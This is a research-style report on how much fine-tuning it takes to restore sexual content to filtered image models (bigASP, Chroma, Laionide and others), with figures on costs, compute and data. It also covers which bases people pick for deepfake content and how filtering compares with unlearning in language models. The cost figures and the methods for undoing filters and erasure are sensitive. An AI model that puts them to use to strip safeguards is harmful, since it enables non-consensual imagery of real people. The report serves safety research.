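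By that test, the filter worked far better than the one used for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which still generated exposed body parts for one in eleven I2P prompts. OpenAI also trained the large GLIDE model's text encoder as part of the network instead of reusing an existing one. If the small model had the same design, its encoder had learned little about people either.

LAION fine-tuned the small model using computing that Stability AI donated. The first version trained on a million captioned images, twice each. The second used roughly 30 million more, according to LAION. The third started from the second and trained on about 2.5 million images nine times each, or about 22.5 million including repeats. To illustrate the change, LAION compared the third version with OpenAI's model on a prompt about people walking in the rain with umbrellas. In *laionide-v4*, the developer afiaka87 described a later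 version as GLIDE with humans.

OpenAI trained the filtered model for 1.6 million steps. If each step used 2,048 images, as in the large model, that makes about 3.3 billion images, counting repeats. The second and third LAION versions together add about 52 million images, or 1.6% of that. Teaching the filtered model to generate people therefore seems to have taken a small fraction of the original training. However, LAION did not measure how realistic or varied the people were, and some of the generated images had watermarks.

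The project did not try to add sexual content. For the second version, LAION removed images that its own labels marked as sexual, a check it called "better than nothing". The case is still useful because a model that cannot draw people is much further from drawing nudes than one trained on images of millions of clothed people.

Nichol and colleagues also found that a second model could supply some of the missing content without any fine-tuning. They used a CLIP model trained on unfiltered data to score how well a picture fit its caption, and steered the filtered model toward higher scores as it generated each picture. Together, the two models produced some recognizable facial expressions and hateful imagery. Steering another public image model with CLIP gave pictures of roughly the same quality, so releasing the filtered model probably added little to what people could already do.

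### Plans for Stable Diffusion 2

When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, Mostaque compared it to a pizza base that users could top as they liked with DreamBooth, The Decoder reported. DreamBooth works well for adding one person or object, but it was less clear who would pay to add a whole domain.

In a comment on The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected*, a reader argued that putting art and sexual content back into the model would take expensive training "that only companies can afford", and gave the example of NovelAI, a subscription service with its own fine-tuned model. The article raised a similar doubt about the text encoder, since Stability AI had thousands of GPUs and its users did not. Creţu and colleagues later fine-tuned an encoder in their small test with a cartoon character, so fine-tuning the encoder need not be expensive.

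Unstable Diffusion, a community that wanted image models without restrictions, tried to crowdfund its training on Kickstarter. The organizers said $25,000 would pay for training on 75 million images, a third each of anime and cosplay, art, and photographs, according to the plan quoted in GAMINGbible's *AI generated porn project banned from Kickstarter*. Kickstarter suspended the campaign after it had raised over $56,000 from 867 backers, according to Game World Observer.

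These figures are for a planned model. They show what the organizers expected to pay and that several hundred people were willing to help, but not whether $25,000 would have been enough or how well the model would have worked.

### Large fine-tunes of SDXL

Developers have published more about fine-tuning SDXL. It is uncertain how strictly Stability AI filtered SDXL's training data, so these projects are better evidence of how much data and compute it takes to build a general sexual image generator than of how much filtering adds to those requirements.

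The most detailed account concerns bigASP, a model for explicit and ordinary photographic images that one developer trained and released for free. In *The Gory Details of Finetuning SDXL for 40M samples*, the developer reports training version 2 on 6.7 million images. The run covered 40 million images counting repeats, took just under six days on eight rented H100 GPUs, and cost about $3,600.

The reported figures are consistent. At 80 images a second, 40 million images take 139 hours, or 1,111 GPU-hours on eight GPUs. The price is therefore $3.24 per GPU-hour, close to the $3 that the developer usually paid. At least for SDXL, a single hobbyist could afford training that the reader of The Algorithmic Bridge had thought only companies could afford. The price covers only the training run, not the work of collecting, captioning and scoring millions of pictures.

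Unstable Diffusion's plan was plausible at these later prices. At about $90 per million images, its $25,000 would have paid for training on about 280 million images, or nearly four passes through its planned collection.

Training mostly on sexual images also narrowed what the first version of bigASP could draw, as Okawa and colleagues' small experiments might suggest. It could not draw an ice cream cone, which SDXL itself had presumably learned to do. For the second version, the developer added two million ordinary pictures. This largely restored the model's range and also improved the dull backgrounds and flat lighting of its explicit pictures.

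The developer trained version 2.5 on 13 million images, including anime, for a total of 150 million training samples counting repeats. According to *The Gory Details of Finetuning SDXL and Wasting $16k*, the run took about six days on 32 H100s, or roughly 4,400 GPU-hours. The developer puts the total cost at $16,000, including failed attempts. These figures are approximate, since the final run alone would have cost about $16,700 at the quoted rate of $120 an hour for all 32 GPUs.

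Other projects focused on drawings. Pony Diffusion V6 was trained on about 2.6 million safe, questionable and explicit images, according to Stable Diffusion Art's *Pony Diffusion v6 XL*. Roughly half were anime or cartoons, and half were furry art, which shows animal characters with human traits.

Park, Koh and colleagues (2024) trained the first version of their illustration model on 7.5 million images, using each one 20 times, or 150 million counting repeats. Their paper, *Illustrious*, lists other SDXL fine-tunes for illustration that used between 2.1 and 8.4 million images. Their own training data evidently included some sexual material, because randomly leaving out labels during training sometimes led the model to produce unrequested provocative pictures. They solved this by always keeping the labels for such content, so that users could exclude it.

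Park, Koh and colleagues do not report their hardware or training time. BigASP version 2 trained at about ten images a second on each GPU. At that speed, 150 million images would take around 4,200 H100-hours. The bigASP developer also puts the training of Pony and Illustrious in the same range as that of version 2.5.

NovelAI's fine-tune of SDXL was far larger. Ossa, Doğan and colleagues (2024), in *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3*, trained on about 6 million images, mostly in Japanese animation and game styles. Training took about 12 days on 256 H100s, or roughly 75,000 GPU-hours. They report no test of sexual content, so these figures show only how much data and compute they used to adapt SDXL thoroughly to a style of drawing.

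### Chroma and the FLUX models

Chroma starts from FLUX.1-schnell, a newer and larger model than SDXL. According to *Chroma1-HD*, a page by the GPU rental company immers.cloud, Chroma's developer chose 5 million training images from a pool of 20 million, including anime, furry art, other art and photographs. The page lists restoring missing anatomical details among the project's aims. Of the fine-tunes of popular base models described here, this is the most direct claim that a project put back content its base lacked.

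*Chroma*'s developer announced that training took about 105,000 H100-hours, which would cost about $315,000 at $3 an hour. That total covers much more than teaching the model anatomy, because the developer also rebuilt part of the network, cutting it from 12 billion parameters to 8.9 billion.

The base model may also have had some of this ability already, since FLUX.1 generated more images of undressed people after Kim and colleagues fine-tuned it on harmless data.

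| Fine-tune | Base | Images | Hardware and time | What it could generate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laionide, versions 2 and 3 | GLIDE (filtered) | About 30 million, then 2.5 million | Donated computing, no hours given | People | LAION, self-reported |
| bigASP version 2 | SDXL | 6.7 million | 8 H100s, just under 6 days | Explicit and ordinary photographic pictures | Its developer, self-reported |
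| bigASP version 2.5 | SDXL | 13 million | 32 H100s, about 6 days | The same, plus anime | Its developer, self-reported |
| Pony Diffusion V6 | SDXL | 2.6 million | No figure | Cartoon, anime and furry art, from safe to explicit | Stable Diffusion Art |
| Illustrious, first version | SDXL | 7.5 million | No figure | Illustrations, some of them provocative | Park, Koh and colleagues, self-reported |
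| NovelAI Diffusion V3 | SDXL | 6 million | 256 H100s, 75,000 GPU-hours | Japanese-style illustrations | Ossa and colleagues, self-reported |
| Chroma | FLUX.1-schnell | 5 million | 105,000 H100-hours | Varied styles, with missing anatomy restored | Its developer and immers.cloud, self-reported |

### Fine-tuning as a share of the base model's training

One way to check a fine-tune against Creţu and colleagues' standard, that it should take about as much effort as training from scratch, is to calculate

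share = GPU-hours of the fine-tune ÷ GPU-hours of the base model

Fine-tuning bigASP version 2 took 1,111 GPU-hours. The equivalent figure for training its base model is harder to find, because *SDXL* (2023), the technical report on that model, gives training in steps, such as 200,000 steps on images of 512 by 512 pixels, rather than GPU-hours.

Ossa and colleagues write that their total computing budget exceeded that of the original SDXL run. If so, SDXL took less than 75,000 H100-hours, and bigASP version 2 used more than 1.5% as much computing as SDXL. They do not explain how they knew SDXL's total.

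A rough lower limit for SDXL's training compute assumes that SDXL, a larger model, needed at least as much compute as the first Stable Diffusion, which took 150,000 hours on older A100 GPUs. If one H100 does the work of three A100s, SDXL took at least 50,000 H100-hours, so bigASP version 2 used at most 2.2% as much compute as SDXL. By the same method, version 2.5 used between 6% and 9%.

Making a broad, explicit image generator thus took a few percent of the compute used to train SDXL, well short of Creţu and colleagues' standard. The NovelAI model is the only SDXL case that meets the standard, at more than 100%, but its developers chose to use that much compute. They changed how SDXL handles noise, which at first made it produce only noise. Its pictures were coherent again after about 30 minutes, or 128 GPU-hours. The other 99.8% of the training went into fitting the model more closely to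 the new data. High compute use therefore does not show that the base model resisted fine-tuning.

Chroma's computing can't be given as a share of its base model's, because there is no public GPU-hour figure for FLUX.1-schnell. If an H100 again counts as three A100s, Chroma took about twice as much computing as the first Stable Diffusion, so fine-tuning a recent model can take more computing than training an older one from scratch.

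### Why small add-ons cost so much less

All of these projects retrained a model on millions of images to cover a broad domain. Someone who wants only one subject, style or act can train a LoRA add-on instead. *Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) with interruptible GPUs and LoRA*, a tutorial by Gorkii from the computing company SaladCloud, says this takes minutes on a single consumer GPU, and contrasts it with the $600,000 cost of training the first Stable Diffusion. SaladCloud tested small fine-tuning jobs of 1,400 steps each and reported that one took 54 minutes on a consumer GPU despite two interruptions.

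bigASP version 2 took about 1,200 times as many GPU-hours as that job, and Chroma took about 117,000 times as many. The gap in computation is wider still, because an H100 is faster than a consumer GPU. SaladCloud rents out computing and so has a reason to make fine-tuning look cheap, but Creţu and colleagues' 16-minute LoRA run is similar in scale.

Most of the difference comes from the number of images. If a GPU handles v images a second, a run that covers N images, counting repeats, takes

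GPU-hours = N ÷ (3,600 × v)

At bigASP's training speed of 10 images per second per GPU, 40 million images take 1,111 GPU-hours and 10,000 images take 17 GPU-minutes. LoRA saves memory, but each image still has to pass through the whole network, so training a LoRA on 40 million images would also take a long time.

As with DreamBooth, a small add-on needs few images because the model can already generate bodies, poses and lighting. A large run has to teach the model that variety, along with the words for it. If Udandarao and colleagues' finding about finished models carries over to fine-tuning, each gain in quality takes about ten times as many images as the last. This would help explain why developers who want a polished general model go from thousands of images to millions.

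Even fine-tuning on millions of images leaves gaps in what a model can draw. The first version of Illustrious could draw stained glass and swords but struggled with a character covering a wound with the left hand, because too few pictures showed such specific actions. Small add-ons can fill such gaps. Sexual content also includes many specific acts and poses, so people may well want add-ons even for a model that has already been extensively fine-tuned.

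#### One run that many people can use

Only one person or group has to do the compute-heavy training. Once they release a model that can draw varied nudes, others can start from it and train an add-on in under an hour. If a thousand people build on bigASP version 2, its 1,111 GPU-hours of training average about one GPU-hour per person.

Some developers intend their models to be fine-tuned further. Chroma's announcement presents the model as a neutral starting point and says that its long training should make further fine-tuning "a breeze". NovelAI's developers similarly built several other products on V3 in-house. Since NovelAI sells access to its models, its spending does not lower the cost for outsiders unless they obtain the weights. According to the reader of The Algorithmic Bridge, outsiders had already obtained the weights of the company's first model.

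The cost that matters to the developer of a filtered model is therefore what the first person to fine-tune it and share the result would have to pay. A cost of $3,600 would stop most individuals, but one person willing to pay it could make the result available to everyone else. Far fewer people would pay $300,000, though Chroma suggests that even a cost that high would not always prevent it.

Fine-tuning work does not carry over to every new base model. A LoRA add-on for SDXL consists of matrices sized for SDXL's layers, so it doesn't fit FLUX. After two versions on SDXL, the bigASP developer expected that moving to a newer design for the third would take "a mountain of work". If a company filters each new model, the community could have to repeat the work each time, and would probably need to do more as models grow. Filtering might then delay explicit versions of the best models without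 preventing them. The length of the delay would depend on how much people want a new model and how good the older ones already are.

### What successful projects leave out

Published cases probably make success at large fine-tunes look more common and cheaper than it is, because people who fail have no model to advertise and little reason to write about the attempt. The account of bigASP version 2.5 is a rare one that describes setbacks. Its developer spent two months on a plan to use cheaper GPUs before giving it up, and then the training broke down three times, wasting days of rented computing. The developer had already done two successful runs on the same base model, so a newcomer might spend much more, or stop.

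The totals are also weak evidence of the minimum needed to produce sexual content, because none of the developers reported training on smaller and smaller sets until that content stopped appearing. They used as many images as they could collect and afford, partly to improve the drawing, add styles, make the model follow prompts more closely and fix technical problems. Some fraction of bigASP's 6.7 million images might have been enough for recognizable nudes, and two million of the images were ordinary pictures. The totals are best read as amounts that were enough for an ambitious general model.

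These projects also did not publish the share of generated images that contained nudity before and after training, on I2P or any other set of prompts. Without the share before training, readers cannot tell how much of the result came from the fine-tune and how much the base model could already do. This matters most for SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell, whose training data is poorly documented.

Measuring how much more data and compute fine-tuning takes because of a filter also requires a matching unfiltered model. Nichol and colleagues trained a close match for the filtered GLIDE model, with the same size and settings, on OpenAI's full dataset, and used it to study how a model's size affects its images. The two datasets came from largely different sources, so the match was imperfect, and OpenAI released only the filtered model. LAION could therefore fine-tune the filtered model to generate people,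 but could not compare the data and compute this took with what was needed to fine-tune a model trained on images of people from the start.

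## Which base models people chose for sexual content

Someone who wants sexual images has little reason to fine-tune a filtered model if an unfiltered one will do. Filtering could therefore keep people from using a particular model for sexual content even if fine-tuning can undo it. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers' choices shape misuse in this way, based on evidence from open video models and different generations of Stable Diffusion.

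### Ten families of video models

Kamachee and colleagues began with ten families of general-purpose video models from 2024 or later that had more than 10,000 downloads on Hugging Face in the month before October 8, 2025. They looked at more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, but could count content by model on only a few. They chose six Reddit forums (three for sexual content and three for other AI images and videos), the model-sharing site Civitai, and an archive of Civitai's models.

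On Reddit, they searched for each model family's name and counted the results. On Civitai and the archive, they counted matching models with the adult-content filter off and then on, and took the difference as the number of sexual models. The table gives each family's share of the sexual hits and then its share of the other hits.

| Family | Reddit: sexual / other | Civitai and archive: sexual / other | What the developer reported about filtering |
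|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40.1% / 15.8% | 62.0% / 41.2% | One sentence |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 45.5% / 24.0% | 7.8% / 8.8% | Nothing |
| HunyuanVideo | 6.0% / 8.7% | 15.9% / 23.7% | Nothing |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% / 10.9% | 5.9% / 2.5% | Nothing |
| Cosmos | 0.1% / 6.0% | 3.0% / 3.7% | Nothing |
| CogVideoX | 0.6% / 7.9% | 0.7% / 0.8% | Unspecified filtering, by email |
| Mochi 1 | 0.2% / 4.4% | 0.7% / 13.6% | Nothing |

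On both Civitai and Reddit, Alibaba's Wan made up a larger share of the sexual hits than of the other hits, while Mochi 1 made up a much smaller share. Results for some other model families differed between the sites. LTX-Video's share of sexual hits was more than twice its share of other hits on Civitai, but only a small fraction of it on Reddit.

Some model names are also ordinary words, so a search for "mochi" can find rice cakes and a search for "Cosmos" can match any picture of space. These false matches would inflate the two families' shares of non-sexual hits. Mochi 1 had very few sexual hits, but the contrast with its other uses may be smaller than it looks.

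The researchers also counted finished videos on Civitai. Among the four model families they could count, Wan accounted for 94% of the sexual videos and 91% of the others. Its lead in sexual videos is therefore probably due more to its general popularity than to any special suitability for sexual content.

These counts cover sexual content in general, which Kamachee and colleagues used as a proxy for non-consensual imagery. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, measured non-consensual imagery more directly. They collected 24,105 images and videos from the forum 4chan in early 2026 and used a commercial detector to identify the models behind them. The detector attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan and 7.3% to HunyuanVideo. It may misidentify some models, but the result suggests the proxy works reasonably well for Wan.

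The developers' reports about their training data do not explain this pattern. Alibaba wrote that it scored all of Wan's training data for sexual content and filtered it, but gave no threshold or error rate. Mochi 1's developer reported no filtering. CogVideoX's developer reported some filtering, but people seldom used that model on Civitai for any purpose. The other seven developers said nothing about filtering. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten developers, and only CogVideoX's replied.

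Kamachee and colleagues concluded that Wan's filter was not a strong safeguard. That is plausible, but a strict filter followed by fine-tuning could have produced the same counts. The video models therefore provide no clear example of a filter leading people to choose another model.

### Stable Diffusion before and after version 2

Stable Diffusion is a better test because Stability AI documented the filter it used for version 2. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for images tagged with each generation, using three words for sexual content. They found at least 179,345 hits for version 1, at least 300,000 for SDXL and 128 for version 2. The first two figures are minimums because Civitai stops counting at 100,000 results per search.

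They also counted fine-tuned models and gave the ratio of sexual models to others. Dividing the number of sexual models by that ratio gives the approximate number of others.

| Base model | Sexual fine-tunes | Ratio of sexual to other fine-tunes | Other fine-tunes, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | 75,700 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | 930 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | 27,600 |

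Version 1 had about 200 times as many sexual fine-tunes as version 2, and about 80 times as many non-sexual ones. If people had made sexual fine-tunes of version 2 in the same proportion as for version 1, there would have been about 460 instead of 186. Most of the gap therefore comes from a general lack of interest in version 2. The filter may have contributed to this, since people who share models and advice tend to gather around the same base, and those who wanted sexual content were a large part of the community.

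Many users stayed with version 1. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reported that Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face over two years after version 2 was released. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) listed the 30 most downloaded add-ons on Civitai as of January 2025. More than 20 were for version 1.5, and none was listed for version 2. Older add-ons have had more time to accumulate downloads, but version 2 is only slightly newer than 1.5.

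#### The uncertain position of SDXL

Kamachee and colleagues say that Stability AI trained the first generation on sexual images, removed them for the second, and brought them back for the third, SDXL. They acknowledge that SDXL's technical report gives no details about sexual images in the training data. Their main evidence that the company resumed training on such images is the rise in sexual use, so SDXL is not independent evidence that filtering reduces that use.

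Stability AI's own statements, however, suggest that it filtered SDXL's training data. On its *Stable Safety* page, the company says it applies "robust filters" to the training data of every version of Stable Diffusion it developed exclusively. Brooks (2023), testifying for the company before the US Senate, said that it took over exclusive development in 2022, the year before SDXL came out. CXOToday's *Stability AI's Text-to-Image Model* reports a company representative's claim that the company had filtered the new model's data for unsafe images.

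It is unclear from these statements how strict the filter was. The sequence that Kamachee and colleagues describe may be roughly right if the filter was loose. If it was strict, one of the most popular bases for sexual content is a filtered model, and the apparent link between filtering and use does not hold. Only the comparison between versions 1 and 2 is based on a documented change in filtering.

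### Other reasons people may have avoided version 2

Some users blamed the filter. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit commenter who said people abandoned version 2.0 "because it can not generate any NSFW content". This was an exaggeration, since the model still produced exposed body parts for some prompts, but that reputation could have driven people away. However, version 2 also differed from version 1 in several other ways.

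Artnet News reported that version 2.0 dramatically improved image quality and gave users more control. But Weights & Biases, a machine learning tools company, noted that the filter had also made ordinary pictures of people worse. People who made ordinary portraits could therefore have preferred version 1. If so, the filter drove them away by damaging the model, and a more accurate filter might not have done so.

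The new text encoder also made celebrities' names less effective in prompts. According to The Decoder, Mostaque told users that OpenAI's encoder had learned from many pictures of celebrities, while LAION's had not. Sexual images of celebrities therefore became harder to generate because of both the filter and the new encoder.

Version 2.1 came out two weeks after 2.0 with a much looser filter and, according to Stability AI, rendered anatomy better. If the strict filter had been the only problem with 2.0, many users should have moved to 2.1, but Civitai's combined counts for the two versions are tiny. This is only a partial check on how much the filter mattered, because 2.1 kept the new encoder and still removed adult content, and some people may have stopped paying attention by then.

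Existing tools probably helped keep people on version 1.5. ComfyUI Wiki's *Stable Diffusion Models Family* describes 1.5 as still commonly used with community fine-tunes and with ControlNet, a tool for controlling a picture's composition. An add-on made for one base model often doesn't work on another, so the more add-ons 1.5 had, the more people lost by leaving it.

Existing add-ons do not easily explain why people stayed with version 1.5 in the first few weeks after 2.0 was released. Version 2.0 came out only about three months after the first Stable Diffusion, in the same month that Civitai launched, so there were few add-ons to lose. SDXL attracted many users in 2023 even though people had been making tools for 1.5 for much longer. Those tools may have prolonged version 1.5's lead, but people gave them up when they liked a newer model enough.

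Licences seem to matter less. Stable Video Diffusion's licence has two sections prohibiting non-consensual intimate imagery, yet the model had the largest share of sexual hits on Reddit. A developer can do little to enforce such terms once people can run the model on their own machines. A licence might still influence which base model a company builds on, but none of these studies tested that.

Images outnumbered videos by about two to one in Cui and colleagues' collection, possibly because video models need more GPU memory. They note that an image model such as SDXL needs 8 gigabytes, while a video model such as Wan 2.1 needs 24. Kamachee and colleagues did not adjust for memory or speed when comparing video models, so some models may have been unpopular because they were too slow or too large for most people to use.

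### The move to Flux

Events after Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024 suggest that quality and ease of fine-tuning can outweigh doubts about a model's ability to produce sexual content. Hawkins and colleagues examined 15,349 fine-tuned models with "Flux", "SD" or "Stable Diffusion" in their names, excluding those with few downloads. They judged from the names and descriptions which were deepfake models, meaning those intended to depict an identifiable person.

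| Base family | Models examined | Deepfake models | Models with a sexual purpose in the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 10,991 | 810 (7.3%) | 411 (3.7%) |
| Flux | 4,358 | 1,271 (29%) | 208 (4.8%) |

Within about five months of its release, Flux had more deepfake models than the whole Stable Diffusion family. Hawkins and colleagues attribute this to Flux's better images and to a design that made customization cheaper. Their figures do not separate versions 1 and 2 of Stable Diffusion, so they do not show whether deepfake makers avoided version 2, which was trained on filtered data.

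They also measure interest in likenesses more than in nudity. Few of the model names mentioned sex, although creators may have hidden a sexual purpose because the hosting sites restrict such models. In the sexual material that Cui and colleagues collected, the detector attributed 15.3% of the fully generated images to Flux and 42.4% to Stable Diffusion and SDXL combined. Flux was the base for 29.5% of the 4,216 fine-tuned models that forum users linked to, second only to SDXL.

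Nobody outside the company that made Flux knows how much sexual content was in Flux's training data. But at least one project, Chroma, set out to restore anatomy that its Flux base lacked. People may choose to fine-tune a model despite such a gap if it is good enough in other ways.

### Whether friction reduces harm

Kamachee and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can always enable a filtered model to produce sexual content. They argue that filtering still helps because the extra effort deters some people, even if it cannot stop the most determined. They point out that many people who make non-consensual images are teenagers with few technical skills. They compare filtering to measures against online piracy, citing research in which removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, although people could still find the pirated copies.

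The comparison with film piracy fits the removal of harmful models from websites better than it fits data filtering. A person who cannot find a pirated film may buy the film legally, but someone who wants a sexual image and finds that a model is filtered may download a different model, with much the same result for the person in the picture.

Unskilled users can also get other people to do the extra work. On the forum that Cui and colleagues studied, they posted requests and a small group of regular producers fulfilled them. The most prolific producer made 780 items. On Civitai, one user had uploaded 975 of the roughly 34,000 celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues found. Extra work for beginners makes little difference if a few experienced people will do it for them, although it could matter more if it discouraged those experienced people.

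Evidence from website bans is mixed. Taking a model down makes it harder to find but often does not remove it for good. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, and Wagner and Cetinic cite reports that people moved about 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, roughly 15% of the 33,804 such add-ons they had counted on Civitai in January. However, Cui and colleagues found that most of the sexual models linked on the forum were on a single archive, where 63% of the models had disappeared from their original site at least once but were still available.

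#### When choosing another model protects anyone

How much a filter reduces what a person can make depends on the alternatives. Let F be the quality of the sexual images that person could make with the new model if its developer had not filtered it, and U the quality from the best unfiltered model already available. Let c be the cost to that person of fine-tuning the filtered model, or of finding a version someone else has fine-tuned, expressed on the same scale. If fine-tuning fully restores the ability, the person can choose between U and F − c, so the filter reduces what they get by

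min(F − U, c)

when F is greater than U, and by nothing otherwise.

Suppose F is 9 and c is 5. If the best unfiltered model scores 6, the person switches to it and loses 3 points of quality. If the unfiltered model also scores 9, the person switches and loses nothing, even though the developer of the filtered model sees almost no sexual use of the filtered model. If the unfiltered model scores 6 but someone shares a good fine-tune of the filtered model and c falls to 1, the person no longer needs to switch and loses only 1 point.

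For pictures of people, users probably lost little or no quality by avoiding the filtered version 2 of Stable Diffusion, because version 1 was already public and drew people better. Version 2's near absence from Civitai is therefore weak evidence about whether the filter reduced the amount of sexual content people made. Wagner and Cetinic found that the share of Civitai images rated not suitable for all ages rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. That rating includes mild material, and the figure covers only one site, but the rise doesn't suggest a shortage of models that can make sexual content.

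A filter protects more when the new model is much better than any unfiltered one, as the first good open model of a new kind would be. Kamachee and colleagues make the related argument that early releases shape the tools and habits that follow. The protection shrinks when another developer releases a comparable model with less filtering, or when someone shares a good fine-tune. For video, Wan is already an alternative, so a new filtered model would have to be clearly better than Wan before its filter could offer much protection.

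## Direct comparisons of filtering and unlearning under the same fine-tuning

How often people use a base model for sexual content is weak evidence of how hard it is to retrain. A direct test would fine-tune a filtered model and an erased model on the same sexual images and record how quickly each starts to produce nudity. A search of the published literature found no study that does this with a text-to-image model. Researchers have run similar experiments on language models, where concept erasure is usually called unlearning. In those experiments, filtered models resisted fine-tuning for longer than unlearned ones, but the margins differed greatly.

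### The nearest image studies

Kamachee and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested open-weight models of any kind under harmful fine-tuning. They cite an unlearning method that helped image models withstand up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content while still learning from harmless images. That is far more than the 300 steps used to test meta-unlearning, but the result does not show whether a filtered model would have lasted longer.

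Other studies make only part of this comparison. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* fine-tunes erased versions of Stable Diffusion on sexual content, but compares them with the original version 1.4, which had already learned to generate it. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) includes a filtered model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, and compares its nudity on I2P prompts with that of erased versions of 1.4. It concludes that filtering alone is not enough, because 2.1 still produces nudity. But 2.1 had the looser of Stability AI's two filters, and the paper compares the models without further training.

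Studies of smaller models have come closer to a direct comparison. *UNO* restored a missing class in both unlearned and retrained generators. *Class Machine Unlearning for Complex Data via Concepts Inference and Data Poisoning* (2024) used the same design for classifiers that label small photographs. It also fine-tuned the unlearned classifier for ten passes through data from only the other classes. Accuracy on test pictures from the missing class was then 3.9% on one dataset and zero on another, so harmless training does not revive every unlearned class.

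The art-free model of Ren and colleagues offers the best evidence from a text-to-image model, although they compared it with an unfiltered model rather than an erased one. They tried to recover Van Gogh's style with textual inversion, which trains a new word vector on example pictures without changing the network's weights. This worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but failed on the art-free model. Lu and colleagues used a similar search to bring concepts back in erased models, so filtering held up better than gentle erasure against this kind of search.

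Ren and colleagues were, however, able to teach the art-free model a style by training adapter weights for 1,000 steps, with five pictures per step. The adapters worked at least as well at rank 1, the lowest rank, as at rank 64. Learning a new style therefore took only a small change to the weights, much like repairing a broken link between a word and a picture.

### Recovery times in language models

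Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) give the clearest recovery figures in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained language models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. A weak filter removed articles classified as biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. A strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The researchers compared the filtered models with one unlearned using RMU, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal signals on a chosen subject.

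The researchers fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary unfiltered model.

| Model | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |

The filtered models needed about seven times as much biology text as the unlearned one. Wikipedia had supplied about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion), so undoing the weak filter took more than half as much biology text as the filter had removed. Biology text was half of the fine-tuning mix, and the whole mix came to about 5% of the original training, well short of Creţu and colleagues' standard for open weights.

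In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a longer test on much larger models. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and filtered out text about dual-use biology, which has peaceful uses but could also help someone cause harm. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. For comparison, they took an unfiltered model and applied circuit breaking, which redirects a model's internal signals on harmful subjects.

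O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models still resisted recovering the missing knowledge at the end, and the researchers report that they were more than ten times as resistant as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking.

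The test measured a modest ability. The researchers stopped training the unfiltered model once it answered about half of a set of four-choice questions correctly, compared with a quarter for guessing. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Removing these questions makes the results more credible, but the test still consisted of exam questions rather than a complex task.

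Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that the advantage of filtering depends on whether it removes whole documents or acts on individual tokens. They used both approaches to filter medicine out of the training data for models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. One token method left the medical words in the text but did not train the model to predict them, and the other replaced them with a blank marker. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it matched an unfiltered model, using the learning rate that worked fastest for each.

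| Treatment of the 1.8-billion-parameter model | Medical tokens needed to recover, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 1 |
| Dropping whole documents | 1.5 |
| Leaving medical tokens visible but not training on them | 3 |
| Replacing medical tokens with a marker | 13 |

Dropping whole documents, the most common kind of filtering, barely beat unlearning. Documents about other subjects often contain some medicine, and a document filter has to either keep those passages or drop the whole document. The other studies also filtered whole documents but found that filtering beat unlearning by much more, so the subject, the size of the model and the choice of unlearning method probably also affect the result.

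Larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their original training with every method Rathi and Radford used. The decline was steeper for RMU than for filtering, so filtering's advantage grew with model size, even though filtering gave larger models proportionally less protection.

### Why the filtered models recovered more slowly

In Rathi and Radford's tests, the model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, was initially worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models. Its error fell steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while the filtered models improved gradually. Before fine-tuning, a capability test would have made RMU look like the strongest safeguard, although it was the easiest to undo.

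Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, isolated the effect of earlier training by making two models behave alike. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two were nearly indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model picked it up much faster.

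Lee and colleagues also trained a network with random starting weights to copy the English-only model, to rule out an effect of the copying itself. This network relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. They found the same pattern when they removed multiplication and division from a model that could do arithmetic. Two models can therefore give the same answers while one still contains most of what it needs to relearn a subject.

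This suggests a way to make unlearning last. Lee and colleagues suppressed an ability, damaged the model's weights, and then trained the damaged model to copy the suppressed one. They set the damage with

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

where θ is the suppressed model's weights, N is random noise, β is the scale of the noise and α is the amount of damage. At α = 0 the weights are unchanged. At α = 1 nothing of the old model remains, and copying amounts to training a new one. With enough damage, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as one trained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing.

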